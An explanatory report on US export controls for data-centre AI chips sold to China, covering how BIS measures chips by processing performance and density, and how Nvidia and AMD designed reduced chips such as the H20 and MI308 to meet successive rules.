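# Designing data-centre AI chips for China under US export controls

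## Background: the chips, the controls and the Chinese market

Data-centre AI chips are the processors that companies use to build and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, a US company, is the leading supplier, and AMD is its best-known US rival. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips may go to China, and US chip makers have been looking for products that the rules allow and that Chinese data centres will buy.

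A product can pass the first half of that test but fail the second. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of chips from its older Hopper generation under US licences. The Straits Times, in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, reported that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. By then the Chinese government had restricted imports of the H200, the Hopper chip that Washington had approved for sale. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

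### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results, billions of times. Nvidia's chips began as graphics processors (GPUs), which work out many parts of a picture at once, and this parallel arithmetic also suits AI models well. A chip that specialises in such arithmetic for AI is called an AI accelerator.

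An accelerator's usefulness in a data centre depends largely on three properties. The first is computing power, the amount of arithmetic it can do each second. US rules express this as total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations per second with the number of bits in each, because a chip can do more operations per second at lower precision.

Memory bandwidth is how many gigabytes per second the chip can exchange with its memory. The weights of a large model do not fit on the processor, so they sit in separate memory chips and the processor has to keep fetching them. The fastest type of memory chip, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes in stacks beside the processor in the same package. Graphics cards use a cheaper type called GDDR.

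Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips and the rest of the system. The US licensing rule of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. Any memory traffic that the interconnect figure leaves out must be counted in the memory figure, so a designer cannot keep it out of both by routing it over an unusual connection.

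Training, which builds a model from data, depends most heavily on computing power and interconnect. Each chip processes a share of the data and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors. The chips then combine these changes, update the weights and repeat the process, so a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in Nvidia's *2023 Annual Review* (2023) that a language model with tens of billions of artificial neurons needs thousands of GPUs working together over high-speed networking.

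Inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests, depends more on memory. A chatbot writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read all the weights from memory again. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes per second. The chip can then read the weights at most 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 pieces of text a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Computing power matters more when an operator serves many users on each pass through the weights, and while the chip reads the user's question, because all of that text is available at once. A model too big for one chip also needs fast links between chips. A chip maker that has to cut something can therefore cut computing power, keep the memory fast and still have a respectable inference chip. The January 2026 rule limits memory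 bandwidth as well as TPP.

### How the licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which it keeps a list of controlled goods and can require a licence to export them. The list covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under entry 4A090.

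If a chip falls below all the limits in 3A090, that entry does not stop its maker from shipping it to an ordinary commercial customer in China. Above the limits, the maker has to apply for a licence, and BIS and other agencies decide together under a published review policy. That policy may be a presumption of denial, under which they refuse the licence unless there are exceptional reasons to grant it, or case-by-case review, under which they judge each application on its own facts.

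The January 2026 rule changed only the review policy, so the H200 still needs a licence for China. BIS moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for applicants who submit certifications about supply, customers, security and testing, or commit to submitting them before export. Other applications for these chips still face a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the presumption.

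The export controls depend on who owns the customer as well as where it is located. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in that group or in Macau, even if the company itself is elsewhere. For example, they need a licence to send these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

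US rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Under the foreign direct product rule, roughly, the US controls a good made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is such a product. BIS extended this rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Other versions of the rule cover other cases, and a recent penalty shows how broadly they apply. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and car software in Germany with equipment derived from US technology. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its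 affiliates would receive them, so it needed US licences. It had none, and in June 2026 BIS fined it about $36 million.

Case-by-case review of the H200 covers only exports from the United States, while a shipment straight from Taiwan to China remains under the presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to go to the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests them (it may take samples from a batch) and the importer owes a 25% tariff.

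The controls can change quickly. The 2018 Act allows BIS to issue rules without asking for comments first, and the January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. After the first controls, companies asked for longer delays before rules took effect, but Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. This is reasonable on security grounds, but it is hard on chip designers, whose products take years to develop and may face a different limit when they are ready.

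### The aim of the controls and the size of the market

BIS announced the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), aiming to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military applications. The version of the rule that Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published a few days later cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Whether the controls address those concerns is disputed.

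In the year to January 2022, its last full financial year before the controls, Nvidia earned $7.1 billion of its $26.9 billion in revenue, or 26%, from customers with billing addresses in China and Hong Kong. The following year, which included the first months of the controls, the figure was $5.8 billion, or 21%. These totals cover everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for games, and gaming revenue fell worldwide that year, so the controls do not account for the whole drop. A billing address also does not always show where a chip ends up.

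The usual figure for China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the controls is a quarter, as given in *Nvidia is reportedly making another China-focused AI chip* (Lim, 2024). Fortune (2023), reporting on Nvidia's results that November, attributed about a quarter to China and the other places affected by the rules combined, so China's own share may have been somewhat smaller. If a quarter is about right for the year to January 2022, when data-centre revenue was $10.6 billion, Nvidia's data-centre sales to China were worth some $2.7 billion a year. Its licensed Hopper sales to China nearly matched that in a single quarter of 2026, an indication of how much the market for AI chips has grown.

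### Turning points since 2022

The US has alternately tightened and loosened its export controls, and after 2024 security was not its only motive. Miller & Chevalier's survey describes growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and BIS suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms because of trade talks with China.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS adds advanced AI chips to the control list and requires a licence to export them to China. |
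| October 2023 | BIS redraws the limits, which now cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first version. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for further reduced chips, including Nvidia's H20. |
| July to August 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 after all and asks for 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. |
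| January 2026 | BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of computing power abroad to Chinese companies; Nvidia stops shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have sorted all countries into three tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and did not enforce it, but the rule remained in the regulations until BIS repealed it on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

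### Four routes to the Chinese customer

A chip maker can take an existing design, cut one or more specifications until the chip falls below the limits, and sell it without a licence from BIS. This is the simplest route in principle. But as Lim described it in mid-2024, Washington kept tightening the rules as Nvidia designed chips to comply with them, and Chinese customers were wary of paying for a weaker product.

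A chip designer can instead apply for a licence to sell an older chip at full strength, such as Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best. Under the licence, the total computing power shipped to China in a given product may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The US government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government must also allow the chips into the country.

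Chinese firms can also use chips that never enter China. A maker sells its most advanced products to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the data centre rents computing time to Chinese firms over the network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this practice grew as the controls tightened, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top ten importers of AI chips. Many companies believed renting was lawful, but BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited it. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already in place if an operator changes how it uses them.

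The remaining option is to leave the chip fast but build in a mechanism that limits its use, for example by checking where it is, capping how many other chips it can work with, or shutting it down when an authorisation runs out. A government could then regulate what a buyer does with a chip, whereas today it mostly regulates which chip the buyer gets. So far this is more a proposal than a way into the market. The certifications in the January 2026 rule cover testing, quantities and customer checks, and a maker gains nothing under them by adding such a mechanism.

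## How the rules measure a chip

A designer can use a chip's datasheet and die area to work out whether 3A090 covers it. The calculation has changed since 2022, but the older versions still matter because Nvidia and AMD designed each of their cut-down chips to stay within the limits in force at the time.

### The October 2022 test

The first version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding traffic to its memory. Requiring both made sense for training, which depends on computing power and on communication between chips.

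But a designer only had to bring one of the two figures under its limit. Nvidia cut the speed of the dedicated links on its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

Cutting link speed by a third slows training by less than a third, because chips spend much of each step calculating on their own and engineers can overlap transfers with the arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its October 2023 rule that some chips outside the first controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule therefore dropped interconnect from 3A090, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) noted, so the 4,800 limit now applied however slow the links were.

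BIS did not say why it removed the interconnect limit instead of lowering it. A lower limit would probably have led to another chip with slightly slower links. In reply to a commenter, the agency wrote that it was retaining the interconnect measure in the revised 3A090, but the revised entry contains no such limit. An interconnect limit remains in 3A991.p, a much weaker entry that ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists among the October 2022 additions. That entry covers chips that can perform 8 trillion operations per second or exchange 150 gigabytes per second with other chips. An AI chip not covered by 3A090 generally falls under 3A991.p, and an ordinary commercial customer in China can buy it without a licence.

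### Total processing performance

The 2022 rule multiplied bits by operations but never defined an operation. Commenters complained that the industry had no consistent definition either, and BIS agreed. With its technical advisory committee it wrote a new formula, total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the computation in an AI model. The industry conventionally counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. So 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) on a datasheet.

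The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running total at 32 bits therefore counts as an 8-bit chip. Most AI chips support several formats, so the designer calculates the total for all the processing units on the chip in each format and takes the highest result. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 teraflops at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

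The formula uses the highest speed that the maker claims in its own manuals or brochures, so a maker cannot lower the figure by quoting a cautious one. The formula is more lenient about chips that can skip multiplications by zero, as many can. Makers advertise the higher speed that results, but TPP counts only the speed on dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing.

Nvidia's brochure gives the H200's 16-bit performance as 1,979 teraflops, which assumes that the chip skips zeros. The dense rate is half that, 989.5 teraflops, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second.

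TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the H200 does twice as many operations of half the length, so its TPP is the same as at 16 bits. At 32 bits it reaches 67 teraflops, a TPP of 2,144. The rules use the highest figure, so the H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit.

US customs officers also use TPP. The 25% tariff that these chips incur on their way through the United States applies to chips with a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within a set range, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026). The H200 is almost exactly in the middle of the TPP range, so the range in effect describes that one product.

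### Performance density

The October 2023 rule added a measure of how tightly a designer has packed the computing power:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one package can hold several. The applicable area covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers have used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors do not count, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon. For example, if a chip with a TPP of 2,000 does its arithmetic on a modern die of 400 square millimetres and handles its inputs and outputs on an older die of the same size, its density is 5 rather than 2.5, because only the modern die counts.

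BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one. The H200, for example, has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.45. A chip with the same kind of circuitry on a die of 240 square millimetres would have a TPP of about 4,670. A limit on TPP alone would not cover that chip, and three or four of them could do as much arithmetic as an H200. A limit on density would cover it, because TPP falls in proportion to die area and the density stays at 19.45.

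The density limits apply only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The same circuitry on a die of 80 square millimetres would stay below that threshold, and about ten such chips would equal one H200. Building a cluster this way would be expensive, because the buyer would need ten packages, ten sets of memory and a great deal of wiring to match each H200. It might still be feasible, since 3A090 no longer limits how fast chips may exchange data.

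### The thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reprinted all of 3A090 in February 2025, with the same limits as in October 2023. The January 2026 licensing rule did not amend the control list. The November 2026 rule did amend it, but Holland & Knight describe changes to licence exceptions and chip factories' duties, and none to these limits.

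| Entry | TPP | Performance density | A data-centre chip for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or notice to BIS |

A chip in 3A090.b can go to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice and can refuse the exception. The exception does not cover exports to military users. BIS described these chips as less powerful than those in 3A090.a but still good enough to train large AI systems if the buyer has the resources. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly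 Bigger Yard* (2023) called this tier a "gray zone" and warned that chips in it might later need licences.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay out of both tiers. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H200, but with most of the arithmetic units disabled, and reaches 148 teraflops at 16-bit precision.

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20's TPP was below 2,400, so its density had to stay under 3.2, and it was about 9% below that limit. Another 32 points of TPP, about 1.4% more, would have brought the chip to 2,400. The density limit would then have dropped to 1.6, and the H20 would have been in 3A090.b.

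The thresholds left Nvidia little room to do better than the H20. At a TPP of 2,400 or more, a density below 1.6 requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and standard lithography machines cannot print a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres. A two-die chip could exceed 2,400, but only to about 2,700. Between 1,600 and 2,400, the chip needs a die of more than 500 to 750 square millimetres, depending on its TPP. The strongest single-die chip that 3A090 leaves unrestricted therefore has a TPP just under 2,400 and a die of at least 750 square millimetres. The H20 is very nearly that chip, and Nvidia paid for a full-size die on an advanced process to sell 15% of its computing power. A better manufacturing process does not help, because the designer would have to leave the extra transistors idle or spread them over more silicon.

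### Chips for other uses

These tiers are for chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. Any other chip is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a die of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7. If it is a data-centre product, it falls in 3A090.a and its maker needs a licence for China, but if it is a graphics card for games, it needs no licence under this entry.

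BIS made the exemption to keep the new limits from covering more consumer chips as those chips improved. The density limits would have covered them early, because an ordinary graphics processor made on a modern process is dense even when it is small. The exemption ends at 4,800, however, and that figure does not rise as consumer chips get faster.

A chip for other uses that reaches 4,800 can go to China under the NAC exception, with the same 25-day notice. In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) placed transactions that need no notice, such as a transfer between companies inside China, under a separate exception called ACA.

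The distinction depends on the maker's intentions and sales material, which don't limit how a buyer uses the chip. A data-centre operator can buy a card marketed to gamers. BIS seems to have accepted this risk for chips under 4,800, though it asked for comments on how to define the harmless chips more precisely.

Whether a computer is controlled depends on the chips inside it. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that contain only one controlled chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then get around 3A090 by building chips into larger products. BIS's entry for computers covers only general-purpose machines, so it excludes a DNA sequencer, for example.

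### What a chip factory has to assume

A designer knows the TPP of its own chip, but the factory that makes it may know only the circuit layout and what the customer has told it, so a Chinese designer could order a powerful chip from a foreign factory and understate its performance. Since January 2025, a factory has had to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes falls in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless it can show otherwise.

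The factory can rebut the presumption that a chip is restricted with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or that has authorised status. Otherwise it can count transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. The presumption falls away if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the factory or an approved packaging company does the packaging. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, that limit corresponds to 300 square millimetres of silicon. The H200's processor, by comparison, has about 80 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

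Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP, because a phone processor can have tens of billions of transistors and still be of little use in a data centre. But a factory can check the count without relying on the customer. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in places where these chips already need a licence (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose designers cannot qualify for "authorised" status and so need BIS approval.

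### The limit that came by letter

In April 2025 the US government ended licence-free sales of the H20 without changing 3A090. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing the next day and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments.

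The filing contains no thresholds. The commonly cited limit for memory bandwidth is about 1,400 gigabytes per second, roughly a third of the H20's 4,000. That figure is not in 3A090 or in the January 2026 rule, which limits memory bandwidth only as a condition of case-by-case review, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. Holland & Knight's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no bandwidth limit either, so the 1,400 figure seems to come only from the letters.

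BIS can impose a licence requirement in this way because its rules cover how a buyer uses a product as well as the product itself. It can write to a company to say that certain exports carry too high a risk of a forbidden use. According to Nvidia's filing, the risk here was that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The export rules define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand teraflops.) About 3,000 H200s would meet the 32-bit figure.

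The letter corrected the main fault in the 2023 test, which ignored memory bandwidth although inference depends on it. An H20 can read 70 gigabytes of model weights at most 57 times a second and an H200 at most 69 times, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H200's TPP. The "combination" in Nvidia's filing presumably stops a designer from trading one kind of bandwidth for the other.

A rule made by letter binds only the company that receives it, and outsiders cannot comment on it beforehand. A new entrant cannot look up the limit it has to design for.

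### How good the measures are

The main merit of TPP is that anyone can calculate it from published figures and check it in a laboratory. It can also predict training performance well, because training consists largely of dense multiply-accumulate work. A chip with three times the TPP can do up to three times as much of this work, provided that its memory and links keep up. The same is true when the chip processes a long prompt during inference.

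BIS can also limit the quantity of chips by adding up their TPP. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply at 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, and dividing by the 15,832 TPP of one such chip gives 758. The limits in 3A090 apply to each chip separately, and the entry doesn't limit how many chips a customer may buy. Seven H20s together have more TPP than one H200.

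TPP is a theoretical peak, so it doesn't reflect the effect of software. Real programs reach only part of that peak, and how much depends on the code that divides work among the processing units and moves data. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore run at quite different speeds in use. Nvidia's software is mature, so TPP probably understates its chips relative to those of a newer rival. Better software can also make a chip faster after it has reached China, without changing its TPP.

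Because TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, a maker can't raise or lower a chip's TPP by quoting a different number format. But the work a developer gets out of a given TPP depends on the format the model needs. If a developer learns to train a model at 8 bits when it used to need 16, the H20 does 296 trillion operations per second instead of 148, while its TPP stays at 2,368. Each such advance loosens the limits a little without any change in the rule.

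TPP gives little weight to the 64-bit arithmetic that many physics simulations need, including those used in weapons design. A chip that reached 24 teraflops at 64 bits, and scored no higher in the shorter formats, would have a TPP of 1,536, below every limit in 3A090. For comparison, the H200 reaches only 34 teraflops at 64 bits. This gap shows how closely BIS fitted the measure to AI, but it matters less because the separate control on supercomputers covers a large machine whatever chips it contains.

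The rules set no limit on a chip's memory capacity, though companies that apply under the January 2026 rule must state how much memory is in the package and have an outside laboratory confirm it. A chip with more memory can hold a larger model without splitting it across chips, which saves time and requires fewer links. By February 2025 the control list also had an entry, 3A090.c, for HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. That entry does not apply when the memory shares a package with a chip whose main function is processing, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy this HBM separately could still buy it attached to an H20.

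Chip makers design products just below any sharp limit, as the H20's 32 points of headroom show. BIS could lower the limit, but that would catch more harmless chips, and makers would design new products just under the new figure. It could make the limit less abrupt, as it did with the notice requirement in 3A090.b, though a maker that wants to avoid the notice can design below that tier too. Or it can act without publishing a number, as in April 2025. Designers then have no figure to aim for and have to weigh the chance that a chip that complies when production starts will need a licence before it is sold.

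## Reduced chips made for China, 2022 to 2025

Twice between 2022 and 2025, the US government set a test for which chips to restrict, Nvidia reduced only the specification that decided the result, and Chinese companies bought the new version until Washington changed the test to cover it. But Nvidia could not sell a later design, the B30A, without a licence, and the Trump administration never agreed to one. AMD and Intel also made reduced chips, on a smaller scale.

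| Chip | Parent | What Nvidia cut | What it kept | On sale | Licence needed from | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links to other chips, from 600 to 400 GB/s (−33%) | Computing power and memory | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | H100 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s (−56%), and 64-bit arithmetic | Computing power for AI, and memory | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months |
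| H20 | H100 | Computing power, from 990 to 148 teraflops at 16 bits (−85%) | Links, and memory faster than the H100's | Early 2024 | April 2025 | About 14 months |
| L20 | L40 | Computing power, by about a third | Memory | Early 2024 | Outside the April 2025 letter | No US cut-off |
| L2 | L4 | Computing power, by about a fifth | Memory | Early 2024 | Outside the April 2025 letter | No US cut-off |
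| B30A | B300 | Half of the computing power and half of the memory | Speed of each remaining part | Never | The outset | None |

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

In August 2022, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the US government restricted exports to China of the A100, then the company's leading data-centre chip, and the H100, its upcoming replacement. BIS published its general rule in October, and Nvidia chose to stay below the rule's limits by reducing interconnect speed.

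The result was the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, so the work was under way at about the time the rule came out. Nvidia could move this quickly because the A800 needed no new silicon. An A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes per second each, and eight of them provide 400 gigabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the other main specifications were unchanged or nearly so.

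The limit of 600 gigabytes per second counted traffic with the server's main processor as well as traffic over the chip's dedicated links. An H100's connection to that processor can carry up to 128 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's cut to 400 gigabytes per second of dedicated links therefore left the H800 at 528 in total, with room for only one more link under the limit.

The H800 followed in March 2023 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*, 2023). Nvidia would not disclose how it differed from the H100. Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, reported that the chip-to-chip transfer speed had been cut by about half, to around 300 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on H800s, shows that the speed was actually cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and that 64-bit arithmetic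 was also slower.

The 64-bit cut is a little odd, since the 2022 entry for AI chips had no separate limit on 64-bit speed. Nvidia probably made it because of the control on supercomputers. The cut barely affected AI customers, because they train and run models in much shorter number formats.

Cutting link speed to 400 gigabytes per second slowed the H800's links more than the A800's, relative to the chips they were based on. The export limit stayed at 600 while Nvidia's chips got faster, so the A800 had a third less link speed than the A100, and the H800 had less than half that of the H100. Chinese customers still bought the H800. Nvidia confirmed to reporters that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, and DeepSeek made up some of the lost speed with extra network adapters.

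The rule BIS announced on 17 October 2023 ended sales of both chips to China. The A800 had been on the market for eleven months and the H800 for seven. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reports that Nvidia had recently launched both in the United States for small company installations and workstations, which gave it another market for them. Slow links between cards matter little to a buyer with only a few of them.

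### Less computing power: the H20, L20 and L2

The October 2023 test no longer counted interconnect, so Nvidia reversed its approach. On 9 November, 23 days after the rule was announced, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips and would begin mass production within a month. The three analysts, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, had thought the rule closed every loophole.

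The H20 was the most important of the three. Nvidia gave it 85% less computing power than the H100 but more and faster memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, which it can read at 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads them at 3,350. Patel and colleagues calculated that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, though this depends heavily on the kind of work.

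The H20 shipped with the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, although Tom's Hardware had expected the new chips to have slower links as well. The H800 had nearly the opposite limits, with all of the H100's computing power for AI but under half of its link speed.

The L20 and L2 are cards for ordinary servers, with cheaper GDDR memory and no dedicated links. Nvidia designed both to stay close to the thresholds without crossing them. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 on a die of 609 square millimetres, so its density is 3.14, just under the 3.2 at which the notice requirement begins. The L2 is a reduced version of the L4, a modest card for running trained models. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 on a die of 294 square millimetres, and the 2023 rule covered it because its density of 6.6 is above the 5.92 limit. Nvidia cut the L2's TPP to 1,544, and since the density limits apply only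 from a TPP of 1,600, they do not cover the L2 despite its density of about 5.3.

The H20 reached China in early 2024 as the replacement for the H800, and at least one retailer was listing the L20 and L2, Tom's Hardware reported. Sales seem to have started slowly. Lim reported that Nvidia said in May 2024 that its data-centre revenue in China was down significantly since the October 2023 rule. By July, though, SemiAnalysis was forecasting that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s that year for about $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 each.

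Demand then rose sharply. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s between 27 January 2025, when its quarter began, and 9 April, when the licence requirement arrived. That is about $1.9 billion a month, nearly twice the monthly average that SemiAnalysis had forecast for 2024.

### How the H20 ended

Nvidia disclosed that the April 2025 letter had ended licence-free sales of the H20 and that the company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Its shares then fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, so it had few other buyers for the chips it had already made.

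The final charge was $4.5 billion, and Nvidia said it had been able to reuse some of the materials. The charge lowered the company's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%. Nvidia also had $2.5 billion of H20 orders that it could not ship before the quarter ended, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The lost revenue came to $10.5 billion over less than four months, more than twice the charge, though news coverage at the time concentrated on the charge.

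Nvidia had responded to the previous two rounds of controls by reducing its chips further, but in May Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said the company could not reduce the H20 any further to comply, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy* reported. The letter targeted bandwidth, and after the 2023 rule, the H20's remaining selling points were its fast memory and fast links. A version without them would have had a seventh of an H100's computing power and little advantage over a Chinese chip or a good graphics card.

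Washington changed course in July. Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences, and it began filing applications. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the controls a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. This fits poorly with the government's justification three months earlier, which was the risk that the chips would be used in Chinese supercomputers. The US government granted the licences in August and expected Nvidia to give it 15% of the revenue.

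Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. It sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the earlier write-down. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that China sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). The issues persisted, with Chinese officials by then pressing companies to stop buying the chip. That August, the press reported that Nvidia was telling its suppliers to stop work on it.

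Nvidia's annual report puts total revenue under the August licences at approximately $60 million. In March, the company had been earning that much from the H20 a day. Nvidia says in the report that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing because no competitive product could win approval from both Washington and Beijing.

### AMD and Intel

AMD first tried the MI309, a cut-down version of its MI300 accelerator, but according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H800* it was still too powerful to export without a US licence. AMD then made the MI308 for China. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), filed a week after Nvidia received its letter, AMD disclosed that the MI308, like the H20, now needed a licence, and that the company might lose up to $800 million on stock and purchase commitments. AMD booked roughly that amount in the second quarter, which pushed it to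 an operating loss of $134 million (AMD, 2025).

AMD (2026) reported MI308 sales to China of about $390 million in the last quarter of 2025, more than six times what Nvidia earned from the H20 under its August licences. AMD reversed $360 million of its earlier charge and expected another $100 million of sales in early 2026. Its net loss on stock and commitments for 2025 was about $440 million. A company that has written off a reduced chip can still recover a good part of the money if it gets a licence while customers want the product.

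The sales themselves were not very profitable. AMD says the MI308 revenue and the reversed charge together added $430 million to its gross profit. Subtracting the $360 million reversal leaves about $70 million, or 18% of the MI308 revenue, which suggests a margin far below AMD's company-wide 54%. The payment to the US government may account for part of the difference.

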